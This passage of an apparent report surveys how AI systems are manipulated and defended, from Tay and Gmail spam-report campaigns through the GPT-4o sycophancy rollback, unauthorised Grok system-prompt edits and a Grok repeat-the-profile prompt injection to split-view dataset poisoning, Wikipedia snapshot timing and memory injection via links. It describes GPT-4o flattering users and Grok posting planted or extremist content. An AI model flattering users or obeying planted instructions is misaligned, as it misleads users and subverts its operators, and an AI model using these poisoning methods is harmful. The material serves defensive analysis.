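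But Lee did not say how the attack worked, and PCWorld reported only that many people believed Tay had learned the phrases it repeated. An unprompted slur could also have come from the text Microsoft used to train Tay before its release. Microsoft could have tested this by giving the same prompts to the version it launched and the version it shut down, but Lee reported no such comparison.

Microsoft began by deleting the worst tweets. When that wasn't enough, it took Tay offline less than 16 hours after launch, according to Ethics Unwrapped's *A.I. & Trust* (2025), a University of Texas case study. By then Tay had tweeted more than 96,000 times (Wikipedia, *Tay (chatbot)*), or at least 100 times a minute, far too fast for people to check each tweet. The shutdown cut off ordinary users as well as the attackers. Outsiders still don't know how many accounts took part in the attack or what share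 of Tay's conversations they supplied.

### Gmail

Gmail users can report that a message in their spam folder isn't spam, and Google's filter can learn from these reports. In *Attacks against machine learning*, an overview based on his anti-abuse work at Google, Bursztein (2018) wrote that some of the most advanced spammer groups regularly tried to exploit this by reporting huge amounts of spam as legitimate. He counted at least four large campaigns between the end of November 2017 and early 2018.

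He did not explain how Google recognised the campaigns as malicious, but Google can check the reports against the mail itself. If thousands of accounts suddenly report messages as "not spam" when every other signal indicates spam, it's hard to think of an innocent explanation. A burst of such reports about a newsletter is more ambiguous, since the filter may have blocked something that thousands of people wanted.

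Bursztein gives general advice instead of saying what Google did after each campaign. He recommends preventing any small group of users or internet addresses from supplying a large share of the training data. An operator can cap the number of examples each user contributes, or give each further report from the same user less weight. For example, if a user's first report counts as 1, the second as 1/2, the third as 1/3 and so on, 1,000 reports from one account have a total weight of about 7.5, but 1,000 accounts that send one report each still have a total weight of 1,000. Bursztein notes that limits on accounts and addresses have helped create a black market in both.

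He also recommends comparing a retrained filter with the previous one before it takes over. In a "dark launch", the new filter processes live mail but its decisions have no effect, so engineers can see which messages the two versions treat differently. If the new version would deliver one sender's mail that the old one blocked, they can investigate without first working out which reports were dishonest. This comparison could miss an attacker who shifts the filter slightly with every update, because each version would look much like the last.

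A fixed test would catch some of that drift. Bursztein calls this a golden dataset, a curated collection of attacks and normal messages that every new version must classify correctly before launch. It detects only the kinds of damage its examples represent, so it would miss the focused attack on a contractor's bid, or a backdoor whose trigger isn't in the dataset.

An operator that punishes people on the basis of feedback can be tricked into punishing the wrong ones. Bursztein describes 4chan users who left thousands of one-star reviews of CNN's app in 2017 to lower its ranking. He advises checking that feedback is authentic before acting on it, and not assuming that whoever benefits from fake support is responsible for it. Google had seen attackers promote legitimate content to cover their tracks or to get innocent people penalised.

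Outsiders can't tell whether any of the four Gmail campaigns changed the filter, how many reports they involved, or how many honest users' reports Google discarded in response.

### VirusTotal

VirusTotal is a website where people upload suspicious files for many antivirus products to scan. Security companies also learn from the files and the resulting labels. Researchers at the antivirus company McAfee, not VirusTotal itself, reported the poisoning case that MITRE ATLAS dates to 2020.

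The McAfee team noticed an unusual rise in reports of one family of ransomware (malware that locks a victim's files and demands payment). Someone had uploaded many samples in a short time. The text inside the files was equivalent, and their code was between 74% and 98% similar. They also all had the same compile time, which is when a program is built from its source code. Separately built versions would normally have different compile times, so the samples probably all came from one original file. The researchers concluded that someone had used metame, a tool that rewrites a program's code, to make altered copies.

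This is good evidence that somebody manufactured the samples, but not that they meant to poison a model. Criminals also rewrite malware to get it past antivirus products. That could explain the working copies but not the broken ones, because a file that doesn't run can't infect anyone. The broken files might have been deliberate poison, a failed attempt at evasion or somebody's test of the scanners.

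The current MITRE ATLAS entry says that the variants would not always run, while an earlier version, preserved in Hack Liberty's *added VirusTotal case-study*, says that most would not. The earlier version also asserts that the samples poisoned the data used to train malware classifiers. Neither version reports measurements of a classifier from before and after the samples appeared. The current entry lists the culprit as unknown, cites no references, and describes no response by VirusTotal or the antivirus companies.

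Later research makes the threat more plausible but does not settle what happened in 2020. Lan, Demetrio and colleagues showed how an attacker could add small malicious patterns to harmless programs so that antivirus products label them as malware. A classifier trained on those labels would learn the mistakes. Checking the labellers' reputations would not help, because the companies supplying the wrong labels are honest.

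### The GPT-4o rollback

OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which made the model flattering, included a reward signal from users' ratings, changes to memory, and more recent data. OpenAI attributed the flattery to its own training choices. In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

Catching this problem required testing the model. Even a perfect detector of malicious users would have found nothing. Limiting each person's votes would probably have done little, because the preference for agreeable answers was presumably spread across many people.

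Before release, OpenAI ran offline evaluations of mathematics, coding, personality and general usefulness, but no test used to approve releases specifically measured flattery. The safety evaluations that could block a launch mostly concerned harm by malicious users. In a small trial with users, known as an A/B test, OpenAI tracked their thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, their preferences between answers and how much they used the model. But OpenAI had trained the model partly to earn thumbs-ups, so more of them could mean better answers or just more flattery.

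A direct test of flattery would probably have revealed the difference. A tester could submit the same essay twice, once as its proud author and once as someone who dislikes it, and count how often the model changes its verdict to suit the user. If the old model did this in 30% of 400 such pairs and the new one in 45%, the gap would be more than four standard errors and very unlikely to be due to chance. The test doesn't depend on which version users prefer.

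Testing also has to cover the finished model. OpenAI often tests changes separately before combining them, and each change in this update had looked beneficial by itself. After a failure, the developer could find the cause by training versions that each leave out one change and repeating the test. OpenAI published no such results.

The one warning from the existing tests came from some expert testers, who felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, though they were more worried about its tone and style than about flattery. OpenAI trusted the trial instead, which it later called the wrong decision. It promised to add tests for flattery, to consider a trial for users who want to give early feedback, and to block launches over problems such as deception or personality even when the metrics look good.

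By Sunday, two days after the rollout finished, OpenAI had concluded that the model wasn't behaving as intended. Late that night the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a developer puts before each conversation, to reduce the harm quickly. The next day it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

A developer can roll back a model without finding the bad data or proving a motive. This also works against poisoning if the developer has kept a version from before the poisoning. But a rollback discards the useful changes in the same update, and it starts only after someone notices the problem. Flattery showed up in ordinary conversations, whereas a backdoor might produce no complaints until an attacker used its trigger. A slower rollout would also have exposed fewer people. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* put ChatGPT's audience at 500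 million people a week.

OpenAI's account is unusually detailed. The software developer Simon Willison called its first statement "relatively thin" but compared the second, published a few days later, to a good report on a service outage. But outsiders can't check how much weight users' clicks had in training or how much they contributed to the flattery.

### Grok's system prompt

In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, began to answer unrelated questions, including one about why business software is hard to replace, with claims about "white genocide" in South Africa. In a statement reproduced in VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout*, xAI attributed the behavior to an "unauthorized modification" to Grok's system prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May. The change instructed Grok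 to give a particular response on a political topic, and whoever made it had bypassed xAI's review process.

Outsiders can't normally edit a system prompt, so this case differs from steering through votes or web pages. It was also easier for the operator to judge, because xAI had to establish only that the edit had skipped a required review, which its own records should show. It could call the edit unauthorised without knowing the motive. VentureBeat considered a political stunt, a protest by a disgruntled employee and a failed experiment all possible.

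xAI restored the earlier prompt and announced three measures. It would add checks to stop employees from changing the prompt without review, publish Grok's system prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub, and have a team monitor Grok's answers around the clock. The review requirement is the only one of these that could stop a bad edit before it reaches users. Monitoring could shorten the delay afterwards. In May it was users who first spotted the problem, according to *xAI blames unnamed unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing white genocide into conversations*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

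Users had also been the first to notice a change in February, when an xAI engineer instructed Grok to censor posts that accused Musk of spreading misinformation. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* reports that xAI blamed that change on a former OpenAI employee. Any steps xAI took afterward did not prevent another unreviewed edit three months later.

xAI didn't identify the person responsible. Nor, as heise online's *Manipulation of the system prompt* points out, did it explain how an unauthorised person had such extensive access or why nobody noticed at first. Grok itself posted that a "rogue employee" was to blame, but a chatbot's text is not a witness statement, and it may only have been elaborating on xAI's announcement. xAI also attributed a later answer, in which Grok doubted the number of Jews murdered in the Holocaust, to the same unauthorised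 change. Testing that explanation would require the altered prompt.

Another failure, in July 2025, shows how hard it can be to tell manipulation from a bad update. Grok praised Hitler and posted antisemitic replies, in some cases without any prompting. Musk first said it had been too compliant with users' prompts and so open to manipulation. xAI later blamed an update that had accidentally restored old instructions, in a statement quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). These included instructions to reflect the tone of the post Grok was answering and not to be afraid of offending people who are "politically correct". Both explanations could be true, because such instructions would make Grok echo extremists whether they were trying to manipulate it or just talking as usual.

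xAI said it had found the responsible lines through ablations, which means removing parts of the instructions and checking whether the behaviour changes. This is far quicker than looking for a bad example among millions of training documents, and an outsider with the full prompt and access to the same model could repeat it. The faulty update was live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the bot.

Publishing the prompts should have made such a check possible, but Willison found that the line about political correctness did not appear in xAI's published prompt history. He recommended that xAI update the public copy automatically whenever it deploys a new prompt. Without that, readers can't be sure that Grok is running on the published instructions.

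### Two cases from 2026

In August 2026 X users got Grok to post false accusations against Musk and a call for his assassination, using the same trick that had worked on Tay. They wrote the text in their own profiles, then asked Grok to repeat the profiles word for word, which it did in public replies. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's Grok Blames 'Prompt-Injection Glitch' After Falsely Accusing Creator* reports that the posts soon disappeared and that some of the accounts were banned.

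The intent is fairly clear, since these people wrote the text themselves and then requested it. They may have wanted to embarrass Musk or just to show that the trick worked. Nothing in the report suggests that Grok learned the accusations, so deleting the posts and blocking such requests could be enough without retraining. xAI had made no formal statement, and outsiders don't know how it chose which accounts to ban. The only explanation was in Grok's own output, which described the episode as a "prompt-injection glitch".

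Another odd behaviour was apparently not caused by an attacker. According to in.gr's *«Οδηγίες συστήματος»* (2026), users noticed that ChatGPT had developed a mysterious fixation on goblins, and OpenAI investigated. The system prompt of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, now contains a rule against mentioning goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons or other creatures unless they are clearly relevant. in.gr learned of the rule from a collection of prompts that a hobbyist in Iceland had persuaded popular chatbots to reveal. Such a rule is quick and easy to add, but it suppresses a habit without removing it from the model's weights.

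### What decided each case

The operators relied on different signals, and most of them published little of the evidence.

| Case | Main evidence on whether it was deliberate | What supports it in public |
|---|---|---|
| Tay, 2016 | Coordination between users | Microsoft's word, and the tweets |
| Gmail, 2017–18 | Mass reports that contradicted the nature of the mail | A count of campaigns |
| VirusTotal, 2020 | Traces of one tool and one original file | Similarity figures and the shared compile time |
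| GPT-4o, 2025 | None reported, and the fault lay in training | A long account of the training and tests |
| Grok, May 2025 | The editor lacked authority | The time of the edit and a description of it |
| Grok, August 2026 | The content of the profiles and the requests to repeat it | Screenshots |

The Gmail entry is partly an inference, since Bursztein did not describe Google's method. None of the operators said that an account's past behaviour was decisive, although Google may well have used it, because Gmail combines its classifiers with a reputation system.

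Checking whether an edit was authorised gave the clearest answer, because a company can compare the edit with its own rules. But the company also decides what counts as authorised. If a senior manager had approved the May change informally, outsiders couldn't have distinguished that from xAI's account. Blaming a coordinated attack or a rogue insider is also less embarrassing than admitting to a badly designed product. The companies' explanations may still be true, and Microsoft did accept responsibility for failing to foresee the attack on Tay, but this incentive is a reason to want evidence from someone other than the company.

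Companies have a legitimate reason to withhold some details of how they detect and respond to manipulation. Bursztein advises operators to give attackers as little information as possible about how their defences respond, and he describes some of Gmail's techniques only as secret. A detailed account of how Google detected four campaigns would help people organise later ones. But this secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking whether Google mistook a group of honest users for attackers.

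Selective disclosure also affects which incidents become known. Tay, GPT-4o and Grok misbehaved in public, so their makers had to comment. A small bias towards one company's products might never attract attention, and an operator that removed it would have little reason to announce it. The Gmail and VirusTotal cases are known only because people who worked in security chose to describe them. Of the first 17 case studies in MITRE ATLAS, 12 are exercises, mostly by researchers, and five are incidents. Only two of the five, Tay and VirusTotal, involve poisoned training data.

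Companies that disclose more can also look worse than their competitors. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (July 2025) credited xAI with publishing Grok's prompts after the May incident and found no such transparency at OpenAI or Google DeepMind for their leading models. Willison could catch the missing line only because xAI had published something to compare it with. Counting known incidents is therefore a poor way to judge which company's systems are easiest to manipulate.

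None of the companies reported how many accounts it had suspected, how many it later cleared, or how many attackers it believed it had missed. Without those numbers, nobody can calculate the precision or recall of their judgements, or say how common malicious users were.

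## Documents and surveys on access controls

Limits on who can write to a channel, and how much, apply equally to attackers and honest users, so the operator doesn't need to work out anyone's motives. But access controls work only if they cover every way in, and the publishers of several popular datasets had left some open.

### Changing a dataset after its publication

Publishers of large image datasets such as LAION-400M often distribute only a list of web addresses with captions, because storing and sharing the pictures would be expensive and raise privacy and copyright problems. Users then download the pictures from the original sites to train on them. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, pointed out that the publisher therefore controls the list but not the pictures. If the owner of a domain name stops paying for it, someone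 else can register it and put a different picture at the same address. The researchers call this split-view poisoning, because the publisher and later users see different content.

For less than $60 a year, an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 pictures. An attack can succeed with far fewer. In their own copy of the dataset, the researchers replaced 1,000 pictures whose captions suited the attack, then trained a model on that copy. The model misclassified a chosen picture in 60% of their attempts. The domains needed for this attack would have cost $1,000 in total.

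To find out whether people still downloaded these datasets, the researchers bought six expired domains from each of ten datasets and logged the requests. They counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. They also searched two datasets for domains that had new owners and now served different pictures. They found only one, owned by a speculator who answered every request with an advertisement and so changed the training data, presumably unintentionally.

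Wikipedia had a different weakness because developers train on periodic copies of the site, called snapshots. Volunteers often undo vandalism within minutes, but a bad edit that gets into a snapshot stays there. At the time, Wikipedia started a snapshot on the 1st and 20th of each month and copied articles in a fixed order. An attacker could usually predict to within about half an hour when a given article would be copied, and edit it just beforehand. From the site's edit history, Carlini and colleagues estimated that malicious edits could have reached 6.5% of English articles, and as many as 25.3% in another language. They expect that bans and limits on editing would prevent an attack on that scale.

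### Hashes, delays and what they break

A cryptographic hash is a short code calculated from a file, and in practice any change to the file changes the code. If a publisher lists the hash of every picture, a downloader can recalculate it and discard pictures that don't match. This stops someone who buys an expired domain and replaces its pictures, but not someone whose picture was already malicious when the publisher first listed it.

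Hash checks also discard pictures with harmless changes, such as those a website has resized. Of the 3.3 million pictures in the 2018 dataset CC3M, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million of them matched their original hashes. A strict check would have discarded 62% of the surviving pictures. Perceptual hashes ignore small changes, but attackers can design a poisoned picture to match the original's perceptual hash.

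After Carlini and colleagues contacted the publishers, six datasets added hashes of their pictures, and the most popular download program gained an option to check them. But three datasets released after the paper had no hashes. Two older face datasets had included hashes for years, yet almost none of the programs people used to download them checked the hashes.

The checksums can also be wrong. A user reported on Wikimedia Phabricator (2025), the bug tracker for Wikipedia's software, that one checksum file for the September 2025 English snapshot had shrunk to 476 bytes, from 124 kilobytes in August. Anyone who wanted that snapshot could not have checked every file, and would have had to either reject it or use it without the protection of a check.

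Carlini and colleagues proposed two ways to protect Wikipedia snapshots. Wikipedia could copy articles in random order over 24 hours, so that an attacker would have to keep a bad edit in place all day. The researchers estimate that this would protect about 90% of articles, since editors take about 2.5 hours on average to catch vandalism. Wikipedia could also hold each snapshot back for a day and apply corrections before releasing it. Of the vandalism that editors catch, they undo about half within five minutes and 90% within a day, so the wait would cut the amount of it left in the snapshot by a factor of five.

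The delay makes the snapshot a day older. Only trusted editors' corrections can count during the delay, because an attacker could otherwise use that time to delete accurate text. Neither remedy stops an edit too subtle for anyone to notice, and both work less well on articles that few people watch.

Wikipedia has since changed its snapshots, though apparently not for this reason. *Publish Dumps 2 to dumps.wikimedia.org and provide only monthly dumps* (Wikimedia Phabricator, 2026) reports that in January 2026 it dropped the mid-month snapshot and introduced an export system that it considers more stable. *Wikimedia Downloads* (Wikimedia Foundation) confirms the monthly schedule. The Phabricator plan does not include a random order or a review period. An attacker now has fewer chances, but if he can still predict when the system will copy an article, he only has to wait longer for the next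 snapshot.

Developers can also use Wikimedia Enterprise, the foundation's commercial service, to get snapshots on their own schedule, which outsiders can't look up. The service offers a live stream of every change too, but a developer who trains on it without waiting would receive vandalism before anyone has undone it.

Delays are useful on Wikipedia because editors clean up in the meantime, but on most of the web nobody does this. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) examined 9,676 pages containing instructions aimed at AI models, all from an October 2025 web crawl, and looked up older copies. Such instructions were already present in 65% of the pages with an archived copy from a year earlier, and in 93% of those with a copy from three months earlier. Even a year's delay would have let most of these pages through.

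Wikipedia is also a small part of training data, supplying 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3. Nearly all the rest come from Common Crawl, where Graf and colleagues estimate that planted comments could reach about 0.13% of documents. They suggest that developers remove comments or filter them separately, give less weight to pages where anyone can post without logging in, and compare successive crawls to find newly added user text. Removing comments would also remove useful discussion. Website owners could instead require a login and limit how often each visitor posts. Since 85.2% of the pages with comments run on WordPress, stricter default settings there could protect many of these pages at once.

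### Recording where data came from

A provenance record lists where each piece of data came from and who has changed it since. The US National Security Agency (NSA) wrote *AI Data Security* (2025) with the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the FBI and agencies from Australia, New Zealand and Britain. The document recommends keeping provenance records in a ledger that users can add to but not rewrite. Whoever changes the data signs the change with a digital key, and the altered version becomes a new entry. Before each training run, the developer checks the database's certificate and aborts the run if the check fails.

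This stops an intruder who quietly edits data after the developer has collected it. It also helps after an attack, because a developer who discovers one bad document can look up everything else from the same source. It doesn't stop an attacker who publishes a falsehood under his own name, since the record of its origin would be accurate.

An attacker can also publish an altered copy of someone else's data. For *Distributed Denial of Science* (2026), researchers downloaded real datasets from open data platforms, changed them so that they contradicted or exaggerated a finding the originals supported, and uploaded the results. Checking a hash won't expose such a copy if the uploader supplied the hash, because it will match the altered file. The user needs a signature from the original publisher, or at least a record that leads back to the original file.

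Such records are not yet routine. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Data Security in Large Language Models*, reviewed 94 studies and listed provenance and traceability among the areas that need more research.

### Insiders and fine-tuning

Least privilege means giving each person and program only the permissions needed for the job. For example, a web crawler needs to add pages to the pre-training data but doesn't need to edit users' ratings. If someone steals the crawler's password, they can do only what the crawler could do. Least privilege doesn't stop a hired trainer who writes bad examples.

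Two-person approval means that a change takes effect only after someone other than its author approves it. This stops a lone insider or a thief with one stolen account, and it may also catch honest mistakes. It fails if the two people collude, if the second approves without reading, or if someone can bypass the rule, as someone did at xAI in May 2025. The software that deploys prompts should therefore reject any change without a second signature, so that the safeguard doesn't depend on employees following the rule. The NSA recommends signatures from the people who make changes, which help identify a culprit afterwards, but its ten general practices do not include a second person's approval.

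Approval by a second person works better for system prompts than for training data. A reviewer can read a few changed lines in a minute, but reading 100,000 training examples at 20 seconds each would take about 556 hours. Careful reading may also miss poisoned examples, since those in the *Phantom Transfer* experiments looked harmless even to a model that had been told what the attack was. For large datasets, the second person can realistically approve only the source, the collection method and the test results. The approval should include the dataset's hash, so that nobody can swap the data afterwards without being noticed.

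Some companies also let customers fine-tune a model on data they supply. If each customer gets a separate copy, poisoned data can't reach the model that everyone else uses, but the customer can still offer the poisoned copy to the public as a helpful assistant. To make this harder, the company can verify its customers, screen their data and test each finished model before it goes into service. These checks stop an anonymous customer with crude data but not one whose examples pass the screening. They also don't affect people who download an open model and fine-tune it on their own computers.

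Organisations that use such a model depend on what its maker tells them. The NSA advises them to get assurances about the training data and to consider requiring formal certification that none of it is known to be compromised. This certification is weak because a developer who has never checked the data for poisoning can truthfully sign it.

### What a cap on ratings costs an attacker

An operator can cap how many ratings it counts from each account, which stops one person from casting hundreds of votes through a single account. An attacker needs more accounts to get around the cap, so the protection it provides depends on the price of accounts.

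The account part of the cost formula from *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* applies here too. If the attacker needs N counted ratings and the operator counts at most k per verified account, the attacker must buy N/k accounts, rounded up, at p dollars each.

The table sets N to 200, the number of poisoned ratings in the main *LLM Hypnosis* experiment, and to 20,000, in case a commercial model needs 100 times as many. It assumes that an account costs $1 if it requires a light check, such as a phone number, and $20 if it requires an identity document. It also assumes that the operator catches none of the accounts.

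| Ratings counted per account (k) | Accounts for 200 ratings | Cost at $1 or $20 each | Accounts for 20,000 ratings | Cost at $1 or $20 each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 4 | $4 or $80 | 400 | $400 or $8,000 |
| 10 | 20 | $20 or $400 | 2,000 | $2,000 or $40,000 |
| 1 | 200 | $200 or $4,000 | 20,000 | $20,000 or $400,000 |

If 200 ratings are enough, even the strictest combination costs only $4,000, which many companies would pay for favourable answers. The cap helps more if the attack needs many ratings or if the operator can find the attacker's accounts. If the operator catches half of them before their ratings count, the attacker has to buy twice as many.

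The period a cap covers also matters. If the operator allows each account ten ratings a month instead of ten in total, two accounts can supply 200 ratings in ten months, so a monthly cap only stops attackers who need to act quickly.

A cap on ratings per person also reduces the influence of honest users. If 900,000 people each submit one rating and another 100,000 submit 30 each, a cap of ten discards 2 million of the 3.9 million ratings, or 51%. Some of the most frequent raters may also be the most careful. Giving each further rating less weight, as Bursztein suggests, is a gentler way to limit them.

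Identity checks raise p. They stop someone who creates thousands of free accounts with a script, but they don't stop an agency that pays 200 real people to vote, since all of them would pass. They also shut out honest people who have no suitable document, and the operator has to protect the records it collects. The operator can apply the cap without showing those records to the people who train the model, by counting each account's ratings before it removes the user IDs.

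### Asking before an assistant remembers

Normally, only the user should decide what goes into an assistant's memory. Microsoft says its Copilot assistant has several protections against instructions from other sources, including filters for known malicious prompts, separation of users' instructions from outside content, and a page where users can view and delete saved memories.

Separating the user's input from document text can stop a command hidden in a document, but not one that a "Summarize with AI" link puts into the user's own input box. If a command saves a note in the assistant's memory, the note may influence several answers before it is deleted.

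Asking the user before saving anything would address both problems. Microsoft does not list this step among Copilot's protections. To work well, the request would have to show the exact text of the note and its source. The user should confirm with a button outside the conversation, because a planted prompt could otherwise include "yes, save this".

Asking users to confirm changes to memory stops a link from saving a note without their knowledge, but it doesn't stop a note that seems reasonable, such as one naming a health website as a good source. Microsoft warns that an assistant told to trust a website may also trust the comments that strangers post there. Users who see confirmation requests many times a day will probably start approving them without reading. The assistant could ask only when a note recommends a company or source, or when the prompt came from a link. This would interrupt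 users less often, but the assistant might misclassify some planted notes and save them without asking.

### What governments recommend and require

The NSA and other agencies published their guidance in May 2025, mainly for organisations that use AI in their daily work. CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025) encourages defence contractors, federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure to review the guidance. The guidance adopts the remedies that Carlini and colleagues proposed for datasets. It also advises organisations to protect user feedback as carefully as training data, because feedback changes the model too.

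NSA's suggestion to add clean data to outnumber the poisoned examples, provided there are only a few, is less convincing. It may help against a planted opinion, but extra clean data did not stop the 250-document backdoor that Souly and colleagues reported five months later.

The speed of a change in a model's performance is weak evidence of intent. NSA also advises that gradual changes more likely reflect natural changes in the model's input, while abrupt ones more likely indicate an attack. But GPT-4o abruptly became flattering without any reported attacker, and a patient attacker can shift a model a little with each update.

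For data from web crawls, which have no trusted curator, NSA recommends relying on agreement between sources, such as accepting a picture's caption only if the two appear together on many websites. This would stop someone who controls one site, but not a promotional network like the one Tang and colleagues mapped, which spread copies across many sites. It would also exclude accurate information that only one site has published. NSA advises organisations that can't check web-crawled data properly not to use it for now, but acknowledges that nobody can yet prescribe a precise way to filter data on that scale.

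The European Union's AI Act is binding, unlike the NSA guidance. Article 15 requires high-risk systems, such as those that sort job applications, to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. A general chatbot does not automatically count as high-risk. Providers must protect high-risk systems against unauthorised third parties who try to alter their behaviour. Where appropriate, this includes measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning and the poisoning of pre-trained components. Providers choose the measures, and the article doesn't specifically require hashes or two-person approval.

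Under Article 15, if a high-risk system keeps learning after its release, its provider must also reduce the risk that biased outputs will feed back into later training. This duty applies whether or not anyone is manipulating the system.

California's Section 3111, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers to publish a summary of the datasets behind their generative AI systems. The summary gives outsiders some information about provenance, but only for whole datasets, so a reader can learn that a developer used public forums, for example, but not who wrote the posts. The law does not limit how many ratings one account can contribute or require an assistant to ask before it stores a memory.

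### What practitioners report

Surveys give some idea of how many organisations take these precautions. In *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives* (2020), Kumar and colleagues interviewed staff at 28 organisations about attacks on machine learning, including poisoning. Staff at 25 of them said they lacked the right tools to secure their systems. The interviews predate ChatGPT, so they don't cover votes on chatbot answers or assistants' memories.

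Grosse and colleagues surveyed 139 practitioners for *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, asking about attacks they had experienced and attacks that worried them. Organisations that had faced threats, or thought they were likely targets, had put more defences in place. Their later survey of 271 practitioners, *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, found that academic studies often assume attackers have more access than they would usually get in practice. Access controls may partly explain the difference, but the survey didn't test that.

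These surveys record what people worry about and what precautions they say they take, but not whether the precautions work. A respondent who reports no poisoning may have failed to notice it. People who answer a questionnaire about AI security may also care more about the subject than their colleagues do. An operator could learn more by hiring testers to get, say, 200 false ratings past its controls. It could then record how many accounts the testers needed, what they paid, and how many honest users the controls blocked in the same period.

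## Records of excluding particular actors and sources

Besides setting general limits, an operator can block or give less weight to a particular person, account, company or website that it has judged to be manipulating its system, and a government can fine whoever is responsible. These measures harm an innocent target much more than a general limit does. They also come after the manipulation, when a model may already have learned from the planted material.

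### Discarding votes, lowering weights and closing accounts

The mildest response to a dishonest rater is to stop counting their ratings. The operator only has to delete them, unless a model has already trained on them, in which case the operator must also retrain the model or return to an earlier version. The operator must also know which ratings came from that rater. Anthropic detaches feedback from user IDs, so it presumably can't identify a banned user's older ratings.

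A developer has better evidence against a hired trainer than against an anonymous user, because it knows who he is, chose his tasks and can ask a colleague to redo a sample of them. Dismissing him ends his access, but his examples stay in the fine-tuning data until someone traces and removes them.

An operator can quietly give an account's ratings or pages less weight instead of closing the account. The main advantage over a ban is that someone who doesn't know he has been caught has no reason to open a new account. But an honest person treated the same way doesn't know either, so he can't object.

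Google's spam policies for web search allow it to rank an offending site lower or drop it from the results. When a Google employee imposes the penalty, Google notifies the site's owner, who can request a review after fixing the problem. Google doesn't send a notice for automatic demotions. The policies also cover "scaled content abuse", which means producing many pages mainly to manipulate rankings, whether people or software write them. These rules apply to search, so they protect an AI assistant only if it relies on Google's results.

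AI developers' records of bans mostly concern misuse other than data poisoning. The threat reports that OpenAI and Anthropic publish mainly describe accounts that used their models to write propaganda, run scams or build malware. Closing these accounts takes a tool away from their users, but it can't stop someone from poisoning a model by publishing web pages, which doesn't require an account with the developer.

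### The laws that Chinese regulators can use

China's authorities have used general commercial law against people who steer AI answers. *Chinese Watchdogs Vow to Crack Down on Consumer Rights Breaches* (Zhang, 2026) reported that the Apollo-9 broadcast of 15 March 2026 prompted the country's market regulator to promise an investigation the next day. GEO companies also hurried to distance themselves from the vendors in the programme. One promised not to offer services that "brainwash AI", according to 聯合新聞網's *廣告變AI引用內容 陸官媒批GEO軟體投餵假資料*.

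Most authorities and commentators thought existing law already covered the abuses, according to Global Advertising Lawyers Alliance's *Regulating AI Marketing In China* (2026). The Advertising Law prohibits false claims and requires advertisements to be recognisable as such. The Anti-Unfair Competition Law covers invented transactions and manipulated reputations, and the Consumer Rights Protection Law gives buyers a right to truthful information. Yi Xu, a Hunan lawyer quoted by 聯合新聞網, would also apply competition law to a vendor that pushes a client's rivals out of AI answers.

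Yi also cites China's 2023 rules on generative AI, which forbid generating false information. It seems less certain that these rules apply, because the Global Advertising Lawyers Alliance describes them as duties for companies that offer AI services to the public, and that may not include a vendor that only posts articles.

*315晚会曝光AI“投毒”灰产链，暴露大模型背后算法高危漏洞* (陈, 2026) cites another lawyer, Shen Cheng, a partner at the law firm JunHe, who says that no law clearly settles whether feeding content to an AI model counts as advertising. He compares this with paid search results, whose legal status was also unclear until the death of Wei Zexi, a student with cancer. Wei had spent nearly 200,000 yuan at a hospital he found near the top of Baidu's results, and the department that treated him turned out to be outsourced. After his death, new rules defined paid search results as advertising and required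 them to be labelled.

The gap matters most for accurate articles. If a paid article that an assistant cites is an advertisement, someone has to label it even if it is accurate. Otherwise, regulators need other grounds to act, and the easiest to prove is usually that the article contains a falsehood.

### Two fines and a court judgment

Both known fines against GEO vendors were based on false claims. 杨 (2026) describes one of the cases in *虚假宣传GEO服务，自己制作牌匾送自己，百付科技被市监部门罚款5万元*. Inspectors visited Baifu, a Beijing company, on 21 May 2026 and found six plaques on the wall with titles such as "most influential brand in China's GEO industry". Baifu had bought them for 2,400 yuan, and none of the organisations named as awarding them was legally registered. The company had also published a picture of an invented AI search result that gave it a score of 99.6, a market share of 49% and a renewal rate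 of 99%. It had adapted these figures from competitors' publicity and paid intermediaries to spread them so that AI search would rank it higher.

The district regulator fined Baifu 50,000 yuan (about $7,400) for false claims it had made about itself, not for anything it had published for others. Baifu accepted the penalty but said the case concerned only its own publicity and had harmed no client.

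In October the Shenzhen regulator fined another small vendor the same amount. IT之家's *给 AI 植入广告涉“虚假宣传”，深圳一家 GEO 服务商被市场监管局处以 5 万元罚款* reports that the company used a "GEO analysis system" to test which content chatbots tended to use, then invented industry ratings and posted them on several social platforms. The regulator relied on two provisions against false publicity.

三易生活's *套取AI收录标准被罚，GEO这门生意越来越难做* (2026), a commentary on the case, argues that a vendor can now be guilty of unfair competition against AI companies even if it publishes nothing false. The reported facts don't support this, since the vendor did invent ratings. They also don't show that it is illegal merely to probe a chatbot by asking it many questions to learn what it cites, which researchers also do to audit chatbots.

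An inspector can check whether a claim is false by asking the company where its 49% figure came from. It is much harder to prove that an article changed an assistant's answers because, as Lian Yunbo told 北京青年报, an answer that is skewed today may be back to normal tomorrow. Responsibility is also easy to pass on, since the brand can blame the vendor, the vendor can call its work optimisation, and the AI company can say it only collected what was online.

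People's Daily Online's *AI firms penalized for fake product review scheme* reports that a court in Hangzhou ordered two companies to pay a social media platform 100,000 yuan for running an AI writing tool that produced product recommendations in the platform's style. With one click, users could publish an account of an experience they had never had. The companies argued that their tool was neutral, but an assistant judge answered that a neutral technology can be used in ways that aren't neutral, and that what matters is where it is used and whom it targets.

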